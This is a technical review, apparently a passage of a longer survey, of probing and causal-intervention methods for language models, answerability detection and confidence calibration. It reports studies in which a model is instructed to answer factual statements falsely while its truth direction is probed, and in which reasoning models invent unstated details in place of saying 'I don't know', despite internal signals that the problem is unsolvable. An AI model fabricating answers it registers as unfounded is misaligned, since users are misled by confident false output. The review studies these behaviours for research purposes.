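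Yetman also objects to defining representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and something that counts as a representation for only one task explains much less. That aim is reasonable, but results from one task do not always hold for another. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares the directions that determine which colour a model reports with those that determine what it concludes from a rule about the colour. In Falcon3, swapping the reporting directions between inputs always changed the reported colour, but changed the conclusion only 49% of the time. Swapping the reasoning directions always changed the conclusion, and changed the reported colour 29% of the time. Yetman could reply that the model has two representations of the colour. Even so, an experimenter who tested only the reports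 would be wrong to assume that the model reasons from the same state.

### Erasing a direction

In an erasure test, a researcher removes the probe's direction from the hidden states at some layer and counts how many of the model's answers change. The researcher then does the same with random directions to measure the effect of the damage alone. If erasing the probe's direction changes clearly more answers than erasing random ones, the later layers depended on something along that direction. That could still be a correlated property rather than the one the probe was meant to read. For example, if a direction for service also carries sentiment about food, erasing it removes both. If no answers change, the model may not use the property, or it may still have the information in another form.

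Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the test to a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to respond incorrectly, and compared its preference for "True" over "False" before and after erasing the direction. Erasing it changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction had a causal effect despite the paper's title.

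The title refers to a finer question, which parts of the direction produce this effect. Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of relatively few directions from a large stock, here 16,384. Each direction dᵢ is called a feature and has a strength fᵢ in a given state. The probe's score is then roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

A feature may point almost the same way as the probe and still contribute little. With an alignment w·dᵢ of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 it adds 0.09 to the score, while a feature with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time:

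| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score (alignment and strength) | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's score over three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the changes do not reflect a general breakdown. At least for this model and layer, a probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model depends on.

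In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of these changes as a sign of causal control, though they say the intervention did not restore honesty. But a constant push towards "False" would produce a similar pattern, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Removing a feature removes both its average value and its variation between statements. Setting it to its average in every state would remove only the variation, so it would better test whether the model uses that variation to tell true from false.

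A null result can be just as hard to interpret. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the nesting depth at each point is known exactly. Probes could decode the depth, with a correlation of about 0.67, yet erasing the depth directions from the hidden states did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. But interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the same directions help determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. A researcher who had tried only the first intervention would have concluded that the model did not use the depth directions.

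### Replacing a state with one from another input

In a replacement test, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property, copies a hidden state from the second run into the same place in the first, and checks whether the first run now ends with the second input's answer. One advantage of this test is that the model itself produced the copied state. If the answer switches, something in that state was enough to change it. Because the test copies the whole vector, the researcher can attribute the switch to the property only if the inputs differ in nothing else. A researcher can narrow the test by copying only the part of the state that lies along the probe's directions.

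If replacing a token's state at one layer doesn't change the answer, nothing after that layer depends on that state in a way that affects the answer, though the model may have used the information earlier. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the final layer of image models that count objects, probes could read the count from the states for the objects, but replacing these states did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. Presumably the model gathers information from the objects in the middle layers and has passed it on by the final layer, where the probe performs best.

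Replacing hidden states can also show that a probe reads a different signal from the one its name suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, where a probe can predict the final answer before it appears. Swapping part of the hidden states often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The swapped part therefore seems to influence what the model writes next but to have almost no effect on its final answer, although the swap was exploratory and may have missed part of the relevant signal.

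*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a close parallel to Villuri and colleagues' model, which always answered YES. A model with 9 billion parameters said "yes" to nearly every question in a set of short logical problems, while a probe separated the correct answers with an AUROC of up to 1.00. When two equivalent problems received different answers, copying a late hidden state from the original problem to its equivalent often restored the original answer. Late states therefore determine the output, but this doesn't show that the feature the probe found is responsible. In a related model, switching off four attention components made the answers more consistent but less accurate. Agreement between answers to equivalent problems rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell by 5.5 points on the original problems and by 7.5 on their equivalents.

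### Steering and the routes it can open

Goldstein and Levinstein describe steering with a simplified Othello example. Suppose that the first number in a model's internal state is 1 when a particular square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. A researcher runs the model on a game in which the square is black and changes the 1 to −1. If the model then prefers moves that would be legal with a white piece there, this is strong evidence that it uses the number to keep track of the board, because the output has changed in the specific way expected if the number represents the square's color, and because −1 is a value that occurs in ordinary games.

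Many steering experiments lack these two advantages. They add a large multiple of a direction to the model's internal state and check whether some behaviour increases or decreases. This can change the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the second is always 0. No later layer uses the first number. A later layer makes the model answer "True" only if the second number exceeds 0.5, so the model ordinarily always answers "False". Now suppose a probe gives the direction (1, 0.1), which accidentally includes a little of the second number. Adding ten times this direction to the state (0, 0) gives (10, 1), and the answer becomes "True". But erasing the direction from the model's ordinary states changes no answers. Steering has shown that the direction can influence the output,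 even though the model's ordinary answers do not depend on whether the statement is true.

Steering may often succeed with a direction that isn't the model's own representation of the concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and compared the resulting directions with each concept's sparse-autoencoder features. The steering vectors that changed behaviour most were nearly perpendicular to those features. However, the comparison assumes that the autoencoder's features are a fair guide to the model's own representation.

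Steering can also change a property other than the intended one. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that steering along a direction for an argument's plausibility biases a model's judgements of its validity, and the reverse. The two directions lie close together, and the closer they are in a model, the more its judgements of validity depend on plausibility. This overlap seems to be a property of the model and not just a flaw in the probe. A researcher who steered along only one direction could not tell which property had changed the judgement. The same doubt applies to directions for answerability and confidence.

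When steering has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or the push may have been too weak, at the wrong layer, or outside the range that later layers can process. In the study of reasoning chains above, a steering experiment failed a check that the setup worked, and the plan fixed in advance required calling the result uninterpretable. This seems right, since without the check the result would have looked like a clean finding that the model doesn't use the direction.

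An apparent steering effect can result from pooling different groups of examples. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered a model along a direction that separates cases where an error in the reasoning carries over to the answer from cases where it does not. In an early summary, the error rate seemed to rise from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. But the data combined three groups of 66 examples, with error rates of 0%, about 0% and about 94%, which average about 31% at any steering strength. Within each group, steering had no effect, whether along the probe's direction or random ones.

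### Directions that are decodable but idle

A direction can predict a label perfectly and make no difference to any answer, even though the information reaches the model's last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the last hidden state be Z itself, and let the model's scores for the two possible answers be

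(0, Z − 2)

When Z is 0, answer 0 scores 0 and answer 1 scores −2. When Z is 1, the scores are 0 and −1. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model always gives it and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state identifies Z correctly every time, and so can anyone who looks at the score for answer 1.

Whether the model "uses" Z here depends on what counts as its output. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the chance of answer 1 is about 12% when Z is 0 and about 27% when Z is 1. If the system always picks the most likely answer, it answers 0 in both cases, so an erasure test that counts changed answers would find no effect. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it answers 1 more than twice as often when 1 is correct. Researchers who report that a model doesn't use a direction should therefore say whether they looked at answers or probabilities.

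Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where in the model an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe along a single direction was informative at every layer from 0 to 15, but when the intervention along that direction was limited to one layer, it had by far the clearest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, a property was decodable only in certain layers, and intervening along one direction had no effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, points out that accuracy doesn't show which of several equally accurate directions, if any, the model uses.

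### How well the interventions work

All these tests assume that the intervention changes the target property and leaves the rest of the state alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how far this is true in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. The target property was whether the subject was singular or plural. The property to be left alone was whether the noun just before the gap was singular or plural, when that noun was not the subject. To judge each intervention, they trained a second set of probes, called validation probes, on separate data in which the two properties were independent.

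Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result. If an intervention should turn "singular" into "plural" and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. Selectivity here measures how little the other property has moved, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's use of the word. If the probabilities for the number of "keys" shift from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

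R = 2CS / (C + S)

In the example this is about 0.75. An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but if its completeness were 0, its reliability would also be 0.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods, two that erased a property and four that tried to turn it into its opposite. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Erasure was far less reliable than changing the value. Linear methods did better in later layers, and non-linear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable methods also had more effect on BERT's predictions, so finding no effect from linear erasure in a middle layer is rather weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that reached perfect completeness on two newer models and was more reliable than its rivals on all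 but one set of sentences.

These measurements also depend on probes. If the validation probe does not detect a second copy of the information, an intervention that leaves that copy in place will look complete. Canby and colleagues reduced this risk by trying both linear and non-linear validation probes, which gave similar results. They interpret a validation probe's output as the degree to which the state "encodes a belief" about the sentence, but the calculation needs only the probabilities, not this interpretation.

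### What use leaves open

A thermostat has an internal signal that carries information about a room's temperature. It uses this signal to switch the heating on and off, and a lamp next to the sensor can make the signal wrong. The signal therefore meets Harding's three criteria for the task of heating the room, but few people would conclude that the thermostat believes the room is cold. A person who believed that might put on a coat or warn a guest, depending on what else they believed and what they wanted, whereas the thermostat's signal can only operate a switch.

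Evidence that a model uses a truth direction when it answers "True" or "False" may not show anything further, such as that the model has beliefs. Yetman stays neutral on whether a language model's representations amount to beliefs or knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations is strong. But they think nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, think that matching internal states directly with beliefs is too fragile, and want such methods combined with severe tests of how a model behaves across many contexts.

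## Answerability signals

Unanswerable questions are a good test of whether a model uses what a probe reads, because a model that used the information could simply decline to answer. When a probe can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, researchers often write that the model "knows" it cannot answer. This can mean at least four things:

- The question has no answer that anyone can properly give. An example is "Did we invent math or discover it?", from SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. This is a fact about the question, not about any model.
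- This model would get the question wrong. "What is the capital of the Comoros?" has an answer (Moroni), but a small model may not produce it.
- The model's hidden states differ systematically between answerable and unanswerable questions. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, use problems such as "n = 17, u = 38, n * t =", with no value for t. A probe may tell the states for this problem from those for a solvable one, whatever the model then writes.
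- The model registers the difference and acts on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, show a model that has to calculate with an operation ⊗ which the problem never defines. It points out the gap and answers "I don't know".

Any of these can be true without the others. A model may sensibly decline to answer the question about the Comoros, even though that question has an answer. A model that declined every question would decline the unanswerable ones without registering anything about them, so acting on the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions means declining selectively.

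### Questions about a passage

Later studies build on a finding from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave three models a question and a passage that did not always contain the answer. In two of the three datasets, they made the unanswerable cases hard by pairing the question with a closely related paragraph.

For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on 800 labelled questions, using the last-layer hidden state of the first token the model wrote. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags). With an ordinary prompt, the probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4 out of 100 across all nine model-dataset pairs. Probes on the first layer, whose states do not yet reflect the surrounding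 text, scored at most 48.4.

The models' replies rarely reflected this difference. On questions people typed into Google, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 5.7 when any attempt to answer counted as classifying the question as answerable, while the probe scored 86.1. The probe can't merely have been detecting that the model was about to decline, because the model hardly ever declined.

However, the ordinary prompt did not mention declining to answer. When Slobodkin and colleagues told the models what to reply if a question was unanswerable, Flan-T5's score on the same questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6, almost level with the probe. On two of the datasets, all three models came within four points of their probes or beat them. On the third, where the answer depends on several paragraphs, they fell short by 3 to 21 points. The models' tendency to answer under the ordinary prompt therefore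 seems to reflect compliance with a request for an answer more than a failure to use information. The added instruction also lowered the models' F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

Slobodkin and colleagues also erased the answerability direction from one model's last-layer state. The model's F1 at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the direction affects its behaviour. But the share of answerable questions it answered exactly also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure damaged something else as well. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether earlier layers had detected that the answer was missing, because a change at the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word.

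### A direction chosen by its effect on declining

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction that separates the two kinds of question and also changes whether the model declines. They used two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. At each layer, and at several token positions after the question, they took the difference of means, pointing from answerable to unanswerable questions. They then added each of these candidate directions to the model's hidden states on a separate set of questions and computed

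steering score = average of log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the reply begins with the first token of "unanswerable". For a question where p is 0.2, the term is about −1.4, and where p is 0.8 it is about +1.4. Lavi and colleagues kept the candidate with the highest average, which in both models came from near the middle layer. A new question's score is the projection of its hidden state onto this direction.

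On the dataset it came from, the direction did slightly worse than a fitted linear classifier, with an average F1 of 83.7% against 86.5% for Llama and 82.4% against 87.8% for Gemma. But it generalized better to other datasets, where its recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the classifier.

Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold. A Llama direction from the dataset with several paragraphs per question detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled SQuAD questions, the same direction detected 78.1%. The direction's ranking of questions carried over to SQuAD, but the score that separated answerable from unanswerable questions differed between datasets.

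Steering had a strong but hardly selective effect. With the largest push along the direction, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. With an equal push the other way, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%. Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction causally influences the decision to decline, which seems right. But the selection rule favors any candidate direction that makes the word "unanswerable" more likely, whether or not the passage contains the answer. The chosen direction may be best described as one for declining, along which the states for unanswerable questions already lie further than those for answerable ones. A sharper test would be to swap only the component along this direction between matched answerable and unanswerable questions, and see whether the model then declines the answerable one.

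Some of the method's classifications that were counted as errors may be correct. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions by hand and judged that 26 had the wrong label. In another case, a passage mentions "MCA agent Lew Wasserman" and the question asks who was a "MAC agent". The dataset labels the question unanswerable, though a helpful reader would assume a typo and name Wasserman.

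### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

In these datasets, a question is unanswerable only in the sense that its passage does not answer it. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied questions without a passage and separated those that have no answer from those that the model gets wrong. The study tested five models from three families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware (120 of each for one model). SelfAware's unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones and some on which there is no scientific consensus.

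Wagner sorted the questions into three groups for each model: those it answered correctly (C), those it answered wrongly although an answer exists (W), and those that have no answer (U). The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so C was the smallest group. Each question then received two scores. One measures answer-confidence, from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. The other comes from a linear probe for answerability on the last hidden state of the prompt. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the standardised averages were:

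| Group | Answer-confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong (W) | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable (U) | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence is high for correct answers (C) and low for both wrong answers to answerable questions (W) and unanswerable questions (U), so it does not distinguish hard questions the model fails from impossible ones. The probe separates U from the other two groups but hardly distinguishes C from W. The other four models show the same pattern, although in Qwen2.5-3B confidence also separates W from U slightly. Even a classifier trained on the confidence measures detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while the probes reached 0.97 to 0.99.

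The vertical part of the L could be an artefact of training, since C and W were both labelled "answerable". Wagner therefore trained a direction on C and U alone and applied it to the W questions. The direction still grouped W with C, and it separated W from U with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. This rules out the shared label as the explanation, but the origin of the questions could still explain the result. SelfAware's answerable questions come from collections of factual questions, and its unanswerable ones come from elsewhere, so a probe that detected only the style of a factual question would also group W with C.

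On the SelfAware benchmark, a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words a question contains, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore says that most of the signal is available from the questions' surface features, and doesn't treat AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 as a measure of an internal representation.

In another comparison, Wagner varied only the country in questions about capitals, official languages or currencies. Methods that use internal states identified obscure countries, such as Nauru and the Comoros, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, while measures of uncertainty in the output reached 0.42 to 0.55. But questions about Nauru have answers, so this result concerns which questions a model is likely to get wrong, not which questions are unanswerable. The labels are also only an indirect measure of error, because Wagner based them on each country's prominence and not on the model's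 mistakes.

The two scores together work better than confidence alone for deciding when to answer. Wagner set a policy that answers only if both scores exceed their thresholds, aiming to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy met both limits. The test set had only 16 questions that the model answered correctly, and the policy kept 12 of those answers (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a threshold on confidence alone. A learned combination of the scores kept 13 (81%).

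### Questions with false premises

CREPE is a benchmark of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them have a false presupposition, which means that they take something untrue for granted, as "Why do people use only 10% of their brains?" does. Both kinds of question come from the same forum and similar dates, so their style differs much less than in SelfAware. Wagner used 500 of each kind and obtained these results:

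| Method | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on answer-confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware, applied to CREPE | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means direction from CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

The hidden states clearly provide information beyond the words here. The probes still score far lower than on SelfAware, as one would expect if style accounted for much of their earlier success. Part of the drop may also arise because recognising a false premise often takes specific factual knowledge, while a philosophical question is easy to recognise as one.

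### What transfer adds

As with Klein's restaurant reviews, a probe can score well by detecting something other than its target, in this case the style of a question instead of its answerability. Style largely coincides with answerability in SelfAware but hardly varies with the label in CREPE. A probe trained on SelfAware that still works on CREPE must therefore have picked up something the two benchmarks share. A high score on SelfAware alone doesn't show this, even with many test questions.

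A transfer test needs collections of questions that differ in wording. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the words of SelfAware's questions, without using hidden states, and applied it to another collection that includes questions that nobody can answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 across both directions of transfer. Researchers had built both collections by taking the answerable questions from factual sources and writing the unanswerable ones separately. A probe's transfer between these collections would therefore be weak evidence that it detects more than wording.

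The transfer from SelfAware to CREPE, at 0.65 to 0.70, is better evidence. It exceeds the 0.59 of a word classifier trained on CREPE itself and is close to the 0.69 to 0.73 of linear probes trained on CREPE. In Gemma 2 2B, Wagner's SelfAware probe distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Transfer in the opposite direction reached 0.64.

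These figures suggest that, on average, unanswerable questions of different kinds shift the hidden states in a partly similar way, but the probe is not reliable enough to judge a single question. At an AUROC of 0.67, it ranks a random pair of one sound and one false-premise question in the wrong order about a third of the time. The shared component could also be something other than answerability, such as how unusual or contentious a question is. The directions that Lavi and colleagues derived from passages also transferred only partly. Even with reset thresholds, they reached an F1 of 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE.

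Other attempts at transfer gave mixed results. Heindrich and colleagues trained probes that were 85–90% accurate on SQuAD. At one layer, the probes also did well on equations with a missing variable, but they did badly at predicting whether the model could tell a celebrity's age.

Kamiński and colleagues compared six models on six datasets and found that probes transferred well between datasets that were missing the same kind of information. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of passages that lacked the answer. In one of the mathematics sets, each unanswerable problem is a minimal edit of an answerable one, and word classifiers fail on it completely, so the probes' success there can't be due to vocabulary.

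But probes trained on SelfAware scored near chance on these edited problems (0.46 to 0.57). When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that could be predicted from the words, scores rose in all six models and passed 0.65 in three. They leave open whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem omits something".

Probes trained on single questions failed more clearly when applied to conversations. When a user revealed a task one piece at a time, the probes classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in most conversations.

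### Telling a model to check the premise

Wagner also tested whether a model can challenge a false premise when told to look for one. Llama-3.1-8B received 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With the standard prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With an added instruction to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

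Wagner then used a probe to choose the prompt for each question. The 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores got the instruction to check, and the rest got the standard prompt. Llama now challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When a random 35% got the instruction instead, the rates were 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from using the probe to select the questions. Qwen challenged 41% of the false premises and 16% of the sound questions with the probe, and 27% of each with random selection.

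The probe makes Llama's challenges more precise, but by less than the rough tripling Wagner reports. With equal numbers of questions with and without false premises, the share of challenges that hit a false premise rises from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of questions had false premises, as in CREPE as a whole, the share would rise from 30% to 50%. The gate also misses many false premises that the instruction alone would have caught. Even when a model challenges a false premise, it may not correct it well. Wagner automatically compared the challenges made under the general instruction with CREPE's reference corrections, which confirmed that Llama correctly corrected 47% of the false premises and Qwen 61%.

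The hidden states under the standard prompt contain information that would help to decide between answering and objecting. Llama's standard answers show no sign of this information, but a system built around the model can use it. These findings don't show that the model cannot use the information without help, because the standard prompt asked for an answer "in a few words", which leaves little room for objections. Wagner's explanation that the model cannot tell which premises are false is also too strong for Llama, which challenged false premises more often than sound ones. When asked directly, Llama separated the two with an AUROC of 0.65, not far below the 0.73 of its probe.

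The comparison also favoured the probe, which learned from about 500 questions labelled by annotators, while the model got one instruction and no examples. The probe may have learned from the labels which features of a hidden state go with false premises, even if the model does not connect the two. A fairer comparison would give the model the same labelled questions, in its prompt or through further training. If it still challenged sound and false premises alike, the case that it has information it cannot use would be stronger.

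### Registering the difference and acting on it

For missing information, a plain instruction can work better than a probe. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide when four models should decline questions from a type of dataset not used to train the probe. The share of questions handled correctly rose from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to decline unanswerable questions raised it to 58–66%. In the two models they examined more closely, the probe's threshold transferred badly and flagged nearly all the mathematics problems but none of the SQuAD questions.

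Liu and colleagues told five models that reason at length before answering to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked necessary information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of such problems. For some of the others, they invented details, such as a handling charge that the problem never mentioned, and for some they kept reasoning until they hit the length limit. Yet by the end of the reasoning, most probes of the models' internal states could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models err knowingly.

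By that stage, though, the hidden states also reflect everything the model has written, so if it has remarked that something is missing, the probe could be detecting that remark. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had reached the limit, the model could then reply "I don't know". These replies are more direct evidence than the probe results that the model registers the problem as unanswerable, because the model itself declines to answer. But each chain of reasoning could be interrupted at many points, so some of these replies may be due to chance. To check, Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave a correct explanation, but the request had already told them that the problem was unanswerable.

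The statement "the model knows it cannot answer" may mean four things. The evidence most firmly supports one of them, that hidden states differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. For questions about a passage, there is also good evidence that models register a missing answer and act on it when the prompt invites them to decline. For false premises, the evidence of selective action is weak, and the better results depend on a probe outside the model. People determine whether a question has an answer, and the probes learn those judgments from the labels. A high answerability score does not mean that the model will answer correctly, since the questions Wagner's models got wrong scored almost as high as those they got right.

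## Whether different confidence measures agree

Wagner measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Other researchers use "confidence" for the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, the agreement among its repeated answers, or the score of a probe. Studies that compare these measures on the same questions often find that they differ substantially in which answers they score as trustworthy, which suggests that they don't all measure one state of the model.

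### What each measure is

- Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is.
- Answer probability comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, researchers rescale the probabilities of the options so that they add up to 1. For a free answer they often take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.
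- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when a prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false.
- P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made without any particular answer in view.
- Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers. A researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p log₂ p over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean "Moroni", two "Mombasa" and one "Nairobi", the entropy is about 1.16 bits. If all ten agree, it is 0.
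- A probe score can mean different things, depending on the labels used to train the probe.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also point out that answer probability can be misleadingly low, because a model may divide its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" even if it always names the right man. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning.

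P(IK) usually comes from a classification head that researchers add to the model and train on whether its answers were correct, although the name suggests a self-report. Kadavath and colleagues note that the trained model might learn how hard a question is in general, not whether it can answer it. They partly tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

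Probes of "confidence" have at least two targets. Some learn from labels that record whether an answer was correct. Others, such as those in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), learn whether the model's sampled answers had high or low semantic entropy, which requires no answer key. If a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the question should get a high score from a probe for agreement among sampled answers and a low score from a probe for correctness.

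A sampling measure called "self-consistency" may track correctness rather than agreement among answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several measures on 1,000 trivia questions put to a small Gemma model. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.554, the uncertainty of the first answer token reached 0.701, and a probe reached 0.805. Self-consistency over ten samples reached 0.999, but this score appears to count how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. Agreement alone could not distinguish a repeated correct answer from a repeated wrong one. If the score does count correct answers, its near-perfect AUROC mainly shows that the model's success on a question rarely varies between attempts.

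### Calibration and sorting

A confidence score is calibrated if about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other level. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

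A score can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. A score of 0.3 for every question has an ECE of 0, because all the answers fall in one bin and 30% of them are right, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another score gives 0.6 to 50 questions, of which 25 are right, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 5 are right. Its ECE is 0.1, because it is 0.1 too high in both bins. But the answers scored 0.6 are five times as likely to be right as those scored 0.2, and the score's AUROC is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for the constant score.

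The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. The Murphy decomposition, which comes from weather forecasting, splits it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

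uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, fₖ is the bin's average score, oₖ is the share of its answers that are correct, and ō is the share correct overall (the base rate). The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how far each bin's share correct is from the base rate, and so how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's answers.

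The constant score has a Brier score of 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the other has 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18. The constant score has the better ECE, even though it is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The other score does help with this, and it has the better Brier score.

### An audit of three measures

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied this decomposition to stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten sampled answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets required factual recall, about popular subjects, obscure subjects and deliberately difficult points, and three contained mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. They pre-registered the study, which means that they fixed their hypotheses and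 the rules for passing or failing them before seeing the results. All three measures were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28.15% correctly:

| Measure | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

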